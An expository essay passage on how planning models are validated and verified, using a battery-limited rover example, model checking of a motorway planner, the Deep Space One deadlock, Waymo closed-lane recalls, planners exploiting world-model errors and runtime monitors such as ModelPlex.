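In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), König, Heinzemann and colleagues describe using model checking on a planner for automated motorway driving that Bosch and the Volkswagen Group company Cariad are developing. The planner decides when to accelerate, brake or change lanes, and its rules are written in C++ rather than in a separate domain model. The team automatically translated more than 1,000 lines of lane-changing code and combined the translation with a model of three lanes of traffic. The requirement was that the car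 must never hit a vehicle in front of it.

The checker found two serious faults:

- The planner tracked only the nearest car ahead in each lane. When that car pulled out and sped away, the planner accelerated, although another car further ahead was braking hard.
- The planner watched only the neighbouring lanes. While it waited to move into the middle lane, a car from the far lane moved into the same gap.

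The running time depended on the number of other cars and the kind of search. A bounded search examines sequences up to a certain length, so it can find a crash but can't rule one out. An unbounded search can do both.

| Other cars | Bounded search | Unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about a minute at most | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about a minute at most | 1 to 7 hours |
| 4 | about 2 minutes at most | 5.7 days |
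| 10 | 19.6 minutes | no result given |

These are averages for runs that finished, and the 5.7-day figure comes from a single run. Some unbounded searches with three or four cars ran for weeks without finishing. The bounded search was fast enough to run on most code changes, and adding more than two cars revealed no new faults.

Every run in the table ended in a crash, so none of them proved the industrial planner safe. König and colleagues did prove a simplified planner of about 100 lines safe after fixing both faults, but they say it is unclear what such proofs mean for a real car. They chose a traffic model that allows too much behavior rather than too little, accepting that the checker would report some impossible crashes rather than risk missing real ones. They then replayed each reported crash in a simulator with the full driving software to confirm it.

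*Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) runs model checking on the robot to plan while the robot is operating. Developers typically check models in advance, because standard model checkers aren't designed to meet real-time deadlines.

### Validation or verification?

Authors use different names for this activity. Penix, Pecheur and Havelund titled their 1998 paper *Using Model Checking to Validate AI Planner Domain Models*, while Havelund's paper with Khatib and Muscettola has "verification" in its title. Cimatti and colleagues call their checks validation.

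Pecheur's report shows why the same check can be called either verification or validation. In a footnote, he counts any mechanised check as verification and reserves validation for human review against what people have in mind. Later he describes the developer's main concern as "the validation of the autonomy model" with respect to the real system, and proposes model checking as a way to address it. The name changes because the footnote classifies the check by its method and the later passage by its purpose. Cesta and colleagues give another reason to call it validation, since they define validation partly as checking that a model accurately represents what human experts know.

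Checking a model against written requirements is more accurately called "verification" than "validation", because the checker compares the model only with the text of the requirements. Many requirements state facts about the world, such as that two cameras can't use the recorder at once. If the engineer who wrote that is right and the model allows both at once, the check has exposed an error in how the model represents the spacecraft, which is the purpose of validation. But if the engineer is wrong, a faulty model could pass and a correct one could fail.

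No written requirement covers the model's error about how much charge the rover uses to cross sand. With the 20-unit reserve built into the model, a model checker finds no violation from any starting charge between 20 and 100. The engine routes the rover directly over sand when it starts with 75 units or more, and the model predicts that it will finish with at least 20. Each trip actually uses 70 units, so a rover that starts with 75 to 89 finishes with 5 to 19. It still sends its image because the new reserve happens to be larger than the 15-unit error, but it may not have enough charge to keep its electronics warm overnight.

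## What makes a model adequate for planning

A model is adequate if it is accurate enough, in the respects that matter, for a stated use. This is a weaker requirement than truth, and it differs from overall accuracy and internal consistency. For example, the rover's model is wrong about sand, but a rover that relies on it fails to send its image from only 15 of the 101 possible starting charges. If every trip began with a full battery, the error would never prevent the rover from sending its image.

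### Why nobody can prove a model true

In *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) argue that nobody can prove that a model of a natural system is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, such as mathematics, where the symbols have fixed meanings. A groundwater model needs data on rock that nobody has fully surveyed, and even the measurements rest on assumptions. They suggest that the same limit applies to many models in biology, economics and artificial intelligence.

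Agreement with observations isn't enough to show that a model is adequate, because different models can produce the same output and errors can cancel out. Suppose the rover's modeller had made a second mistake and entered 30 units for transmitting the image instead of 15. The model would then predict that the sand plan needs 30 + 10 + 30 = 70 units, which is what it actually uses. Every attempt to send an image would succeed, and the battery meter would match the prediction at the end of each trip. But if the goal were only to reach B, a rover with 30 units would set out over the sand and run out of charge on the way.

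Oreskes and colleagues therefore prefer to speak of confirmation, which comes in degrees and grows with the number and variety of successful predictions. Even a well-confirmed model may fail when conditions change. They cite a review of five studies that compared groundwater models' predictions with later events, and none of the models had predicted those events accurately.

### Adequate for what, and in whose hands

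Parker (2020), in *Model Evaluation*, objects that even "confirming a model" is the wrong aim. Modellers usually know from the outset that some of their assumptions are false, because they simplified on purpose. What they can test is whether the model is adequate for a particular purpose. Parker defines this in two ways:

- A model is adequate in one instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose.
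- A model is adequate for a type of use if using it on occasions of that type is very likely to achieve the purpose.

The rover's model is adequate for sending an image if the rover starts with 90 units of charge, but not if it starts with 60. If all 101 starting charges are equally likely, the rover succeeds about 85% of the time. Whether 85% counts as "very likely" depends on how much a failure matters.

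On this view, an adequate model has to suit the combination of its target, user, method, circumstances and goal, not just the target. Parker gives the example of a forecasting model with a simplification that amplifies common errors in the starting data. The same model could work well with a better way of estimating those data. For a planner, the engine is part of the method, so a very detailed model may be inadequate because the engine can't search it in time.

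Overall accuracy can therefore be a poor guide. *Events, Not Pixels* (2026) studied programs that learn to predict the next frames of 26 Atari games. The researchers replaced one predicted pair of frames at a time with the real pair and measured how much the predicted score improved. The errors that affected the predicted score were concentrated where the player scored or the game ended. A model could predict almost every frame correctly and still give a planner the wrong score. Similarly, *When is a model inadequate for a purpose?* (2022) describes how climate scientists excluded some models, or gave them less weight, when estimating future warming but not when estimating certain other variables.

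One worry about this approach is that the stated purpose may be wrong. Oreskes and colleagues criticize a proposal to call a nuclear-waste model adequate if it served to show compliance with regulations, because the regulations might be inadequate. The rover's 10-unit reserve rule had the same flaw. That is a reason to state the purpose as keeping the electronics warm and to check the rule separately.

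Another worry is that this view leads us to blame models for failures with other causes, such as a careless user. Parker replies that calling a model inadequate in one setting doesn't mean we should change the model, since improving the method may be better.

Adequacy is also hard to judge in practice when the people who build something don't know who will use it. Wallis (2026), in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*, argues from a case in microbiome research that adequacy can be a poor tool for evaluating data when its producers are separated from its users. Public planning models have a similar problem, because the people who write them can't foresee every engine and goal. They can still record which parts they checked and how accurate those parts were, so later users can judge whether the model suits them.

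### Five properties of a domain model

McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017), in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning*, propose five properties for judging the models that planners use:

| Property | What it requires | How the rover's model could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | some interpretation makes all the model's statements true | driving requires the rover to be both at A and not at A |
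| Accuracy | the interpretation in the requirements makes them all true | the requirements give 45 units for sand and the model gives 30 |
| Completeness | for a given problem, the model's plans match the acceptable solutions | both routes cost 80 units, so the model allows no plan |
| Adequacy | the modelling language can express what a complete model needs | the language has no numbers, so it can't describe a battery |
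| Operationality | a particular engine finds an acceptable plan within set limits | the engine needs an hour and the mission allows a minute |

Consistency is the easiest to check because it needs no information about the application. McCluskey and colleagues had earlier suggested testing whether any action can break a rule that should always hold, for example that the rover is in only one place at a time. The rover's model is consistent, since its figures would all be true of a rover on firmer sand.

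Their "accuracy" compares the model with the requirements, so if the requirements document also gives 30 units for sand, the model is accurate by this definition but still wrong about the terrain. Their "adequacy" is a property of the language and is much narrower than Parker's. Their "completeness" is closer to Parker's idea. A model can be complete without being accurate, for example if it includes a false description of drilling at a place the rover can never reach.

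But completeness is also stricter than most uses require, because the model must allow every acceptable solution. If a model overstates battery use, it may rule out some good plans, but the planner could still return the image every time. Operationality is the only one of the five properties defined in terms of the engine, and it concerns whether the engine finds an acceptable plan within its limits. McCluskey and colleagues point out that even a new version of the operating system can affect it.

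### No list of preconditions is complete

The rover's model lists only the rover's location and charge as preconditions for driving over sand. A real drive also needs working wheels, motors warm enough to turn and a route that no rock has blocked overnight. If these conditions were added, someone could still think of more. The computer scientist John McCarthy named this the qualification problem.

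In *Missionaries and Cannibals*, McCarthy (1980) uses a well-known puzzle to illustrate what a problem description leaves unstated. Three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a boat that holds two, and the cannibals must never outnumber the missionaries on either bank. A listener suggests walking to a bridge half a mile upstream, since nothing in the puzzle rules one out. After hearing the intended solution, the listener objects that the boat might leak, or have no oars, or that a sea monster might swallow it.

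A planning model can omit ways to fail, such as the sea monster (a missing precondition), and ways to succeed, such as the bridge (a missing action). The planning engine treats whatever the modeller wrote as complete.

McCarthy's proposed solution, circumscription, is a formal way of assuming that nothing prevents the use of the boat unless the known facts imply that something does. Learning that the boat has a leak, for example, can then overturn an earlier conclusion. Convention makes the assumption safe in a puzzle, but in life it is only "a rule of conjecture". McCarthy doubts that probabilities could replace circumscription, because people settle on the normal interpretation before they think of possibilities such as sea monsters.

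Judgements of adequacy depend on the same kind of conjecture. Parker's list of conditions under which a storm-surge model should work includes a climate like today's and no power cuts to the forecasters' computers, and it ends with "etc." A modeller can't complete such a list, but can ask which omissions are likely to cause failures often enough to matter.

### How far a small error can spread

For some models, a proof can bound how much harm an error does. The best-known result is the simulation lemma, which goes back to work by Kearns and Singh on learning agents. It concerns an agent that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and then moves to a new state with some probability. A policy picks the agent's actions. The value V of a policy is its expected total reward, where a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as an immediate one. With a discount γ of 0.95, the highest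 possible value is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … = 20.

Suppose the model has the rewards exactly right but the probabilities slightly wrong. Its transition error ε is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and modelled probabilities of each next state, known as the L1 norm. If ε is at most 0.01, the model puts no more than 0.5% of the probability in the wrong place at each step, because each misplaced amount counts twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra. If V̂ is the value the model predicts for the same policy, the lemma gives

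|V − V̂| ≤ γε / 2(1 − γ)² = (0.95 × 0.01) / (2 × 0.05²) = 1.9

An error of half a percent per step can distort the value by up to 1.9 out of 20, or 9.5%. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that this bound grows with the square of 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of steps that matter.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, explain why this bound is loose. The usual proof adds a fresh 0.5% of misplaced probability at every step, without allowing for what has already gone astray. After 300 steps the total reaches 150%, which is impossible. Lobel and Parr count the probability that is still in the right place, which is at least 0.995ᵗ after t steps. With exact rewards, their bound is

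|V − V̂| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − ε/2))

For the case above this is about 1.74. The improvement is larger when the agent looks further ahead or the model is worse:

| Discount | Transition error | Usual bound | Lobel and Parr's bound | Highest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | 1.9 | 1.74 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 49.5 | 33.1 | 100 |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 495 | 83.2 | 100 |

No general bound can be tighter than theirs, because they construct a case that reaches it. In that case the agent really earns 1 at every step, but the model predicts a small probability at each step of entering a state where it earns nothing from then on. The gap is smaller in most tasks, because one wrong step rarely eliminates all later reward. Also, ε is the model's largest error in any state, including states the agent never visits. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that adds the model's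 error to a term for how far the policy differs from the one that collected the data.

We learn almost nothing about the rover from the lemma. After a drive from 60 units, the model predicts with 100% probability that 30 are left, but the rover actually has 15. The two distributions don't overlap, so ε is 2, its maximum, and even the tight bound is 19 out of 20. A model that was wrong by a single unit would get the same result, because the L1 norm ignores how far apart two states are.

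### Why a planner finds the errors

The lemma compares the predicted and real values of one fixed policy, but a planner uses the model to choose among many. The loss from choosing the wrong one has three parts. For the rover's two routes, the extra charge used by picking sand instead of rock is

- the real cost of sand minus its modelled cost: 45 − 30 = 15
- the modelled cost of sand minus that of rock: 30 − 35 = −5
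- the modelled cost of rock minus its real cost: 35 − 35 = 0

These add up to 10 units. The middle part is never positive, because the engine picks the option with the lowest cost in the model. The loss is therefore at most the sum of the model's errors on the two options. Lobel and Parr use this argument to show that an agent loses at most twice the value error, or about 3.5 out of 20 in the example above. *Exploration and Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator* (2026) uses it to bound the loss from optimizing in an inaccurate simulator.

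A planner tends to choose options whose costs the model understates, so the error on its choice can be larger than the model's average error. The average error over the rover's routes is 7.5 units, but the model understates the cost of sand, the route the engine chooses, by 15. With the correct figure, the engine would have picked rock. If the modeller had instead overstated the cost of sand by 15 units, at 60, the average error would again be 7.5, but the engine would take the rock route, where the error is zero. Overstated costs tend to go unnoticed because the rover doesn't drive those routes.

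This happens even when a model is right on average. Suppose two routes each use 40 units, and the model's figure for each is equally likely to be 30 or 50, independently of the other. The engine picks the route with the lower figure, which is 30 unless both are 50, so on average it predicts ¾ × 30 + ¼ × 50 = 35 units, when the route will use 40. With ten such routes, the average prediction falls to almost 30. The more options the engine compares, the more it underestimates how much its choice will use.

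Smith and Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Economists had already seen it in auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that it can occur even when a model fits its training data very well.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a model as exploitable if it reverses the real-world ranking of two policies. The rover's model is exploitable because it ranks sand above rock. The paper proves that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, any model that doesn't rank them all correctly is exploitable, unless it rates them all the same. A reversal may matter little, because the two policies could be bad ones that no planner would choose, or could be almost equally good. The paper also derives a horizon within which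 a model can't reverse a ranking by more than a chosen margin.

### Experiments with learned models

Most experiments on this effect use world models, which are programs (usually neural networks) that learn from data to predict what each action will do. Since at least 1995, researchers have reported agents that did well in simulation but badly in reality. Tests of planners came later. For example, Boney and colleagues showed a case in which the real result got worse the longer the planner searched, while the predicted result stayed good.

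*A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (Tian, Wen and Li, 2026) measured how often this happens. In one task, Wall, an agent must pass through a door between two rooms. A common planning method, the cross-entropy method (CEM), tries 300 action sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest predicted cost and samples the next 300 from a distribution fitted to those. The researchers ran the current plan in a simulator after every round, on 148 problems. The predicted cost fell throughout, but the success rate rose to 56% after 11 rounds, then fell to 39% after 30 and 28% after 60.

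By round 30, the planner no longer solved 52% of the problems it had solved earlier. Keeping the actions within the range of the training data reduced this to 37%. Tian and colleagues also tried to recognise bad plans from the model's own predictions, but on Wall the predicted cost separated good plans from bad ones no better than guessing. In that environment, the planner was exploiting a fault in the training data, where the recorded positions disagreed with the images.

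*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a maze. It reset the simulator to the same state before running each candidate plan, to compare predictions directly with outcomes. Further optimization mainly improved the model's score for the plan and had much less effect on where the agent ended up.

Errors in the objective can have the same effect as errors in predicting actions. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026), robots planned with a scoring program trained on human preferences. Searching harder reduced the true return on every task except opening a window. With a perfect scoring program, searching harder maintained or improved the return on all but one task, so errors in the learned scores were the main cause of the decline.

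Other results are more reassuring. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed little on a task of swinging up a jointed pendulum. The paper suggests that looking only a short way ahead and replanning at every step limited the effect of model errors. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compared several planners and found them all too optimistic by nearly the same amount, 2.05 to 2.19 when they looked ten steps ahead. It found no evidence that its combined method, which uses gradients as well as random sampling, exploited the model more than sampling alone. However, the study's value estimate was biased towards high outcomes by design, so much of the optimism probably did not come from the search.

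Tian and colleagues also tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. Seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. A learned model doesn't always mislead a planner, but a low average error is weak evidence that it won't. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports that improvements in planning follow a measure based on the model's decisions more closely than they follow its prediction error. The paper recommends taking this measure on a fixed set of candidate plans that have been carried out.

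### The same model with another engine or goal

If planners select for errors, a model's adequacy must depend on which planner does the selecting. Tian and colleagues ran a second method, MPPI, which weights all the sampled sequences by their predicted cost instead of keeping the best 30. These are the shares of solved problems that each method went on to lose:

| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
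|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
| LeWM, moving a cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, two rooms | 7% | 7% |

On Wall, the choice of planner made a large difference with both models. On the other two tasks it made almost none.

The rover shows how this can happen with a written model. Besides its usual engine, which picks the cheapest plan, consider the faulty one that takes the first plan it finds, trying rock, then sand, then a recharge. A third engine always takes the rock route. All three use the same model. The table gives the number of starting charges, out of 101, from which the rover fails:

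| Goal | Cheapest plan | First plan found | Always rock |
|---|---|---|---|
| reach B | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| send the image | 15 | 5 | 0 |
| send the image and keep 40 units | 101 | 5 | 0 |

The best engine by the model's own standard fails most often, because it exploits the model's error about sand most fully. Failure also depends on the goal. If the goal is to finish with 40 units, the usual engine recharges if necessary and drives over sand, because the model predicts that at least 40 will be left. Even from a full battery it finishes with only 30, although the rock route would have left exactly 40.

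A certificate of a model's adequacy would therefore have to name the engine and the goals as well. Replacing the engine, even with a better one, would be a reason to test the model again.

### Caution and its price

One reply is that engineers can make a model safe for any reasonable engine. Suppose the modeller doesn't know which route figure is wrong but is confident that neither is more than 15 units too low. Adding 15 to both gives 45 units for sand and 50 for rock. The rover's charge can then never be lower than the model predicts, so every plan valid under the model will work, whichever engine finds it. This holds for any goal where spare charge does no harm. Some programs that learn action models are designed to give a similar guarantee.

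However, the model with the cautious figures rules out some good plans. It shows that the rover can't send the image and keep 40 units, even though the rover could do so by driving over rock. The engine also still chooses sand, although sand actually uses 10 units more than rock, because adding the same margin to both routes doesn't change their order.

A penalty for uncertainty puts the margin where the evidence is weak. If the rover has often driven over rock but never over sand, adding 10 units to the sand figure alone makes it 40, and the engine switches to rock. Developers can apply this idea to learned models in several ways, such as training an ensemble and distrusting plans for which the models' predictions differ, or limiting how far ahead the planner looks. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, describes scoring each plan under several models sampled from those that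 fit the data. *SAFER* (2026), a paper on planning for self-driving cars, objects that methods like these keep the agent where the model is already reliable and give up any improvement that lies beyond it. For example, a rover that avoids sand because nobody has measured it will never collect the data to show whether sand has the lower figure.

Penalties also fail when all the evidence is wrong in the same way. For example, three models of sand fitted to drives on the same warm day might all wrongly predict 30 units, and an engine that penalizes disagreement between models would then apply no penalty.

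Tian and colleagues changed the planner's objective and left the world model as it was. The model predicts a new state every five actions, and a small additional network estimates the total movement needed to get from one predicted state to the next. If the planned actions don't add up to that total, the planner penalizes the plan. On Wall, this increased CEM's success rate from 39% to 76% and added at most 3.1% to planning time. Correcting the faulty position labels and retraining the model gave 82%. Changing the objective therefore achieved most of the improvement that came from correcting the model, though about a quarter of the plans still failed.

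A cautious model gives a firmer guarantee than any of these penalties, but only if the margin is large enough. If the modeller had added 10 units to each route instead of 15, the model would require 65 units to send the image over sand, and the rover would still fail when it started with 65 to 69 units.

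## Failures in operation and what they can be blamed on

Operators usually learn that a margin is too small when a plan fails. They then have to work out which part of the system to correct, and the failure alone is rarely enough to tell them. Philosophers of science call this the Duhem problem. A wrong prediction is evidence against a whole group of assumptions, but it doesn't show which of them is wrong.

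Suppose the rover's battery meter reads 60 units at the start, the rover follows the sand plan, and no image arrives. At least four different faults could explain this:

| Fault | Reading after the drive | Reading after taking the image |
|---|---|---|
| the model understates the cost of sand by 15 units | 15 | 5 |
| the executive steers badly and wastes 15 units on a detour | 15 | 5 |
| the camera uses 25 units instead of 10 | 30 | 5 |
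| the meter reads 15 units too high | 30 | 20 |

An engineer can recognise a faulty camera or meter from readings taken after each step. To tell a wrong model from bad steering, the engineer also needs a record of the path the rover took. If the meter is at fault, the error is in the starting state that the planner received, and the engine, the domain model and the executive may all be correct.

### A deadlock in flight

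The Remote Agent team had enough information to find the software's fault within a day. The software took control of Deep Space One on the morning of 17 May 1999, and about 20 hours later it failed to switch off the ion drive when the plan required. Nayak, Bernard and colleagues report in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment* that the spacecraft was healthy but the executive had stopped carrying out the plan. The team used the executive's low-level commands to collect more data, ended the run, and had identified the cause by late afternoon.

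The fault lay in the way two of the executive's tasks waited for each other. Havelund, Lowry and colleagues, in *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight*, reproduce the code, in which one task repeated three steps:

1. Check whether a new event has arrived since the last check.
2. If not, sleep until the next one arrives.
3. Send an event to the other task.

If an event arrived just after the check but before the task fell asleep, the task missed it and slept anyway. The other task would not send another event until this one responded, so both waited forever. The programmers should have put the check and the sleep in a critical section, a stretch of code that other tasks can't interrupt.

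This deadlock had not occurred in over 300 hours of system-level testing, during which the two tasks had run through the same steps thousands of times. Even thousands of successful runs can't rule out a rare failure, and these runs were not a random sample of flight conditions. The exact timing of the tasks depends on the operating system and on whatever else is running, and the testers didn't control either.

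A model checker can try every possible timing. In April and May 1997, Havelund and some colleagues had used Spin on another part of the executive. They reduced about 3,000 lines of Lisp to a 500-line model, which took 12 person-weeks, and then spent about a week checking it. Each search took at most 20 seconds. They found five errors. In one, which had the same form as the later flight fault, a task checked for new events, found none, and missed one that arrived before it went to sleep. They recommended a critical section.

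The 1997 verification study found the same kind of bug that occurred in flight two years later, but in different code. Pecheur's *Model Checking for Autonomy Software* concludes that verification had found the flight bug, but the developers wrote the code that failed after the study had ended. Nobody extended the study to cover that code, because the study was meant to try out the technique.

After the flight, the NASA group challenged itself to find the bug over a weekend without talking to the people who had fixed it. Some members read the executive's code and picked out about 700 suspicious lines, and others modelled them and found the deadlock by Sunday morning. This was slightly easier than finding the bug before launch, because the group knew that the failure involved communication between the planner and the executive, and several members recognised the pattern from 1997.

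Remote Agent ran again that Friday, without a patch, and had a different problem. Supporting software outside Remote Agent failed to confirm that the ion drive had changed state, so Remote Agent correctly stopped the start-up sequence. Its record of the spacecraft's state was then wrong, but this did no harm, and the experiment met its remaining objectives. Neither incident is evidence against the planning engine or its model, but the flight is only weak evidence for them because it required just a few plans.

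### Several layers of protection

The developers of the planning agent on NASA's Earth Observing-1 satellite designed it so that a fault in one part would not endanger the spacecraft. Cichy, Chien and colleagues describe this work in *Validating the Autonomous EO-1 Science Agent*, published in the 2005 workshop volume edited by Fox and colleagues. The developers started from a list of hazards and gave each one several independent safeguards. For example, an instrument might overheat if it stayed on too long, so the planner's model paired each command to switch it on with one to switch it off in time. The executive also timed the instrument and could switch it off itself, and the flight software underneath enforced its own limit.

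The team also handed over control in stages. In 2003 the satellite carried out commands that the planner had generated on the ground. The planner then began scheduling observations on board, and in 2004 the agent started choosing new observations based on its own analysis of earlier images. At each stage, the operators relied on only one or two parts they had not already seen working in orbit.

Layered control makes a system safer but can hide which part is faulty. If the flight software switches off an instrument that the planner should have switched off, the instrument survives and the mission looks like a success. Operators will discover the planner's mistake only if the lower layers record their interventions.

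### Robotaxis in closed lanes

Waymo's driverless taxis have produced far more evidence than any spacecraft, but outsiders can see much less of their software. In early November 2026, three of its cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. Another tried to pass highway patrol officers who were holding back traffic. According to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from California's freeways from 11 November, citing "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones". Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports that Waymo then paused freeway rides in all its markets.

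Later that month, Waymo issued a recall covering 4,488 vehicles. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury. At the end of November, the company's only fix was still to keep the cars off freeways.

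Any of several parts could have been responsible. The cars' perception software might not have recognised the closure, in which case even a perfect planner would have treated the lane as open. A model might have wrongly predicted how other traffic would move. The planner might have chosen badly from correct information, or the requirements might have ranked two dangers in the wrong order.

The most detailed public account concerns similar incidents earlier in the year. Waymo described them in a filing to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, which published it as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The table sets that account beside Waymo's statement about the November recall, which The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* quotes:

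| Incidents | Waymo's description | Parts possibly at fault |
|---|---|---|
| April, Phoenix: six | the cars did not recognise ramp closure signs and drove past them | perception, or missing data about planned closures |
| May, San Francisco Bay Area: seven cars | the software wrongly gave priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone | perception, model, planner or requirement |
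| October and November: eleven | in unusual circumstances, a car may "inadvertently enter and continue driving in a closed freeway lane" | any of them |

The "and/or" leaves open whether the cars in May recognised the closure. If they did, they could have set the wrong priority because the requirements ranked the hazards wrongly, because the planner misapplied a correct ranking, or because a model exaggerated the danger from another vehicle. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect blank in July's amended filing and in the original, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records for June.

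The remedy doesn't show which part was at fault either. Waymo improved the recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority, and made cars slow down when they might be in one. It also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff help more. Because it made these changes together, even complete success would not have shown which one mattered. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, yet cars were entering closed lanes again in October, so the remedy was not enough. The public record doesn't show whether an old fault remained or a different one was responsible.

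In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo describes cars that detected a flooded lane on a faster road and slowed down but did not stop. Perception had worked at least in part, so the fault was probably in how the software judged the water or chose a response.

A third recall may have involved a conflict between requirements. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes started moving again while its red lights were still flashing. Waymo also says it designed the software to avoid holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. If that feature made the cars move, the software correctly followed a requirement that its designers had got wrong.

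### What a good safety record supports

Despite these incidents, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026, according to a company analysis that Fortune reported in November 2026. If the comparison is fair, this is strong evidence that the whole system, including its remote staff and its restrictions on where cars may go, was safer than human driving on those roads.

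The record is weak evidence about any single part, because good performance in common situations can outweigh bad performance in rare ones. Suppose that one mile in 100,000 involves a closed lane, or 2,700 of the 270 million miles, and that the cars are 100 times as likely to injure someone on those miles as on an average mile elsewhere. The overall injury rate would rise by about 0.1%, and the reported figure would still be 82%.

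The closed-lane incidents of October and November wouldn't have affected the figure even if they had happened earlier, because nobody was hurt. A mile driven past a road crew counts as safe if the car doesn't hit anyone. Nearly all the miles also came before the software update of June 2026, so they are evidence about earlier versions.

California's decision and Waymo's record are therefore compatible. The department judged the danger that one kind of error posed to construction workers, while the injury rate measures the average danger to everyone from all kinds of error.

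### Simulators are models too

Developers can't wait for every rare situation to occur on the road, so they create many of them in simulators. But a simulator is another model of the world, and tests that use it are only as informative as it is accurate. Suppose the rover's developers test its plans from all 101 starting charges in a simulator:

| Simulator's figure for sand | Simulated failures | Real failures missed |
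|---|---|---|
| 30 units | none | 15 |
| 40 units | 10, from 55 to 64 units | 5, from 65 to 69 units |
| 45 units | 15, from 55 to 69 units | none |

A simulator that copies the figure of 30 from the domain model can't reveal the error, and neither can an oracle derived from that model. The simulator's figure has to come from another source, such as a test drive.

The Remote Agent team used a range of test systems. It tried hundreds of scenarios on the simplest, which used the team's own simulators and ran up to seven times faster than real time. The most realistic used flight computers connected to spare flight hardware, but one of them allowed only ten tests in four weeks. Nayak and colleagues applied results from the simple systems to the realistic ones on the grounds that all of them used the same interfaces and could return the same range of responses. This was reasonable for many faults,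 but it didn't help with the deadlock, which depended on timing that none of the ground systems happened to reproduce.

Brat and Jonsson point out in *Challenges in verification and validation of autonomous systems for space exploration* that buying a more realistic test system only postpones the problem, because someone then has to validate the test system. They conclude that "there is no escaping field testing", and that even field tests on Earth only approximate the conditions on Mars.

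Vehicle regulators have begun to require evidence about simulators as well as evidence from them. The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, on the approval of fully automated vehicles, allows manufacturers to use simulation in their safety case if they show that it is credible. They have to address five properties:

- capability: what the simulation can represent, and the risks of relying on it
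- accuracy: how closely it reproduces measured data
- correctness: how sound its data and algorithms are
- usability: what training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: how well it suits the assessment and the conditions in which the vehicle will drive

Guidelines from the United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules use the same five. Fitness for purpose is close to Parker's idea of adequacy. A simulator that reproduces braking distances well may provide credible evidence about emergency stops, but not about closed lanes if its traffic cones are always upright and evenly spaced.

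### Checking the model during operation

Developers can also check a model's assumptions while the system is running, using a method Mitsch and Platzer present in *ModelPlex* (2014). The method starts with a mathematical model of a controller and its physical surroundings, and a proof that the modelled system always stays safe. The proof applies to the real system only while that system behaves as the model allows. ModelPlex therefore derives a formula that compares one set of measurements with the next and is true only if the model permits the change between them. The derivation is also a proof, so developers don't have to guess which assumptions the safety proof depends on.

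The method produces three kinds of monitor. A model monitor checks whether the physical system has just behaved as the model allows. A controller monitor checks each decision before it takes effect, so that a safe fallback action can replace a bad one. A prediction monitor checks whether a decision will remain safe until the next measurement even if the physical system deviates from the model by up to a stated amount.

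A simple model monitor for the rover shows how this works. Divide the drive over sand into ten equal legs, which use 3 units each according to the model. If the rover starts with b units, and no leg uses more than 3, it will reach B with at least b − 30, which is enough to finish the job from any b ≥ 55. The argument depends on one physical assumption about the drive. If bₖ is the charge after k legs, the monitor checks that

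bₖ₋₁ − bₖ ≤ 3

Each leg really uses 4.5 units. A rover that starts with 60 has 55.5 after the first leg, so the check fails immediately. If the rover can drive back along its tracks using the same energy, it returns to A with 51 units, recharges to 100 and completes the job with 30 left. If the monitor compared readings only at the end of the drive, it would raise the alarm at B, where the rover would have 15 units left and no way to recharge.

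Real meters are also imprecise. If each reading can be wrong by up to e units, the difference between two readings can be wrong by 2e. To avoid false alarms, the monitor should compare the total used so far with the model's prediction and raise the alarm only when the excess is greater than 2e. For a start at 60 units, this gives:

| Largest error in a reading | Alarm certain by the end of | Charge left then | Charge needed to return to A |
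|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | leg 1 | 55.5 | 4.5 |
| 1 | leg 3 | 46.5 | 13.5 |
| 2 | leg 6 | 33 | 27 |
| 3 | leg 9 | 19.5 | 40.5 |

With an error of 3 units, the alarm may come too late for the rover to turn back.

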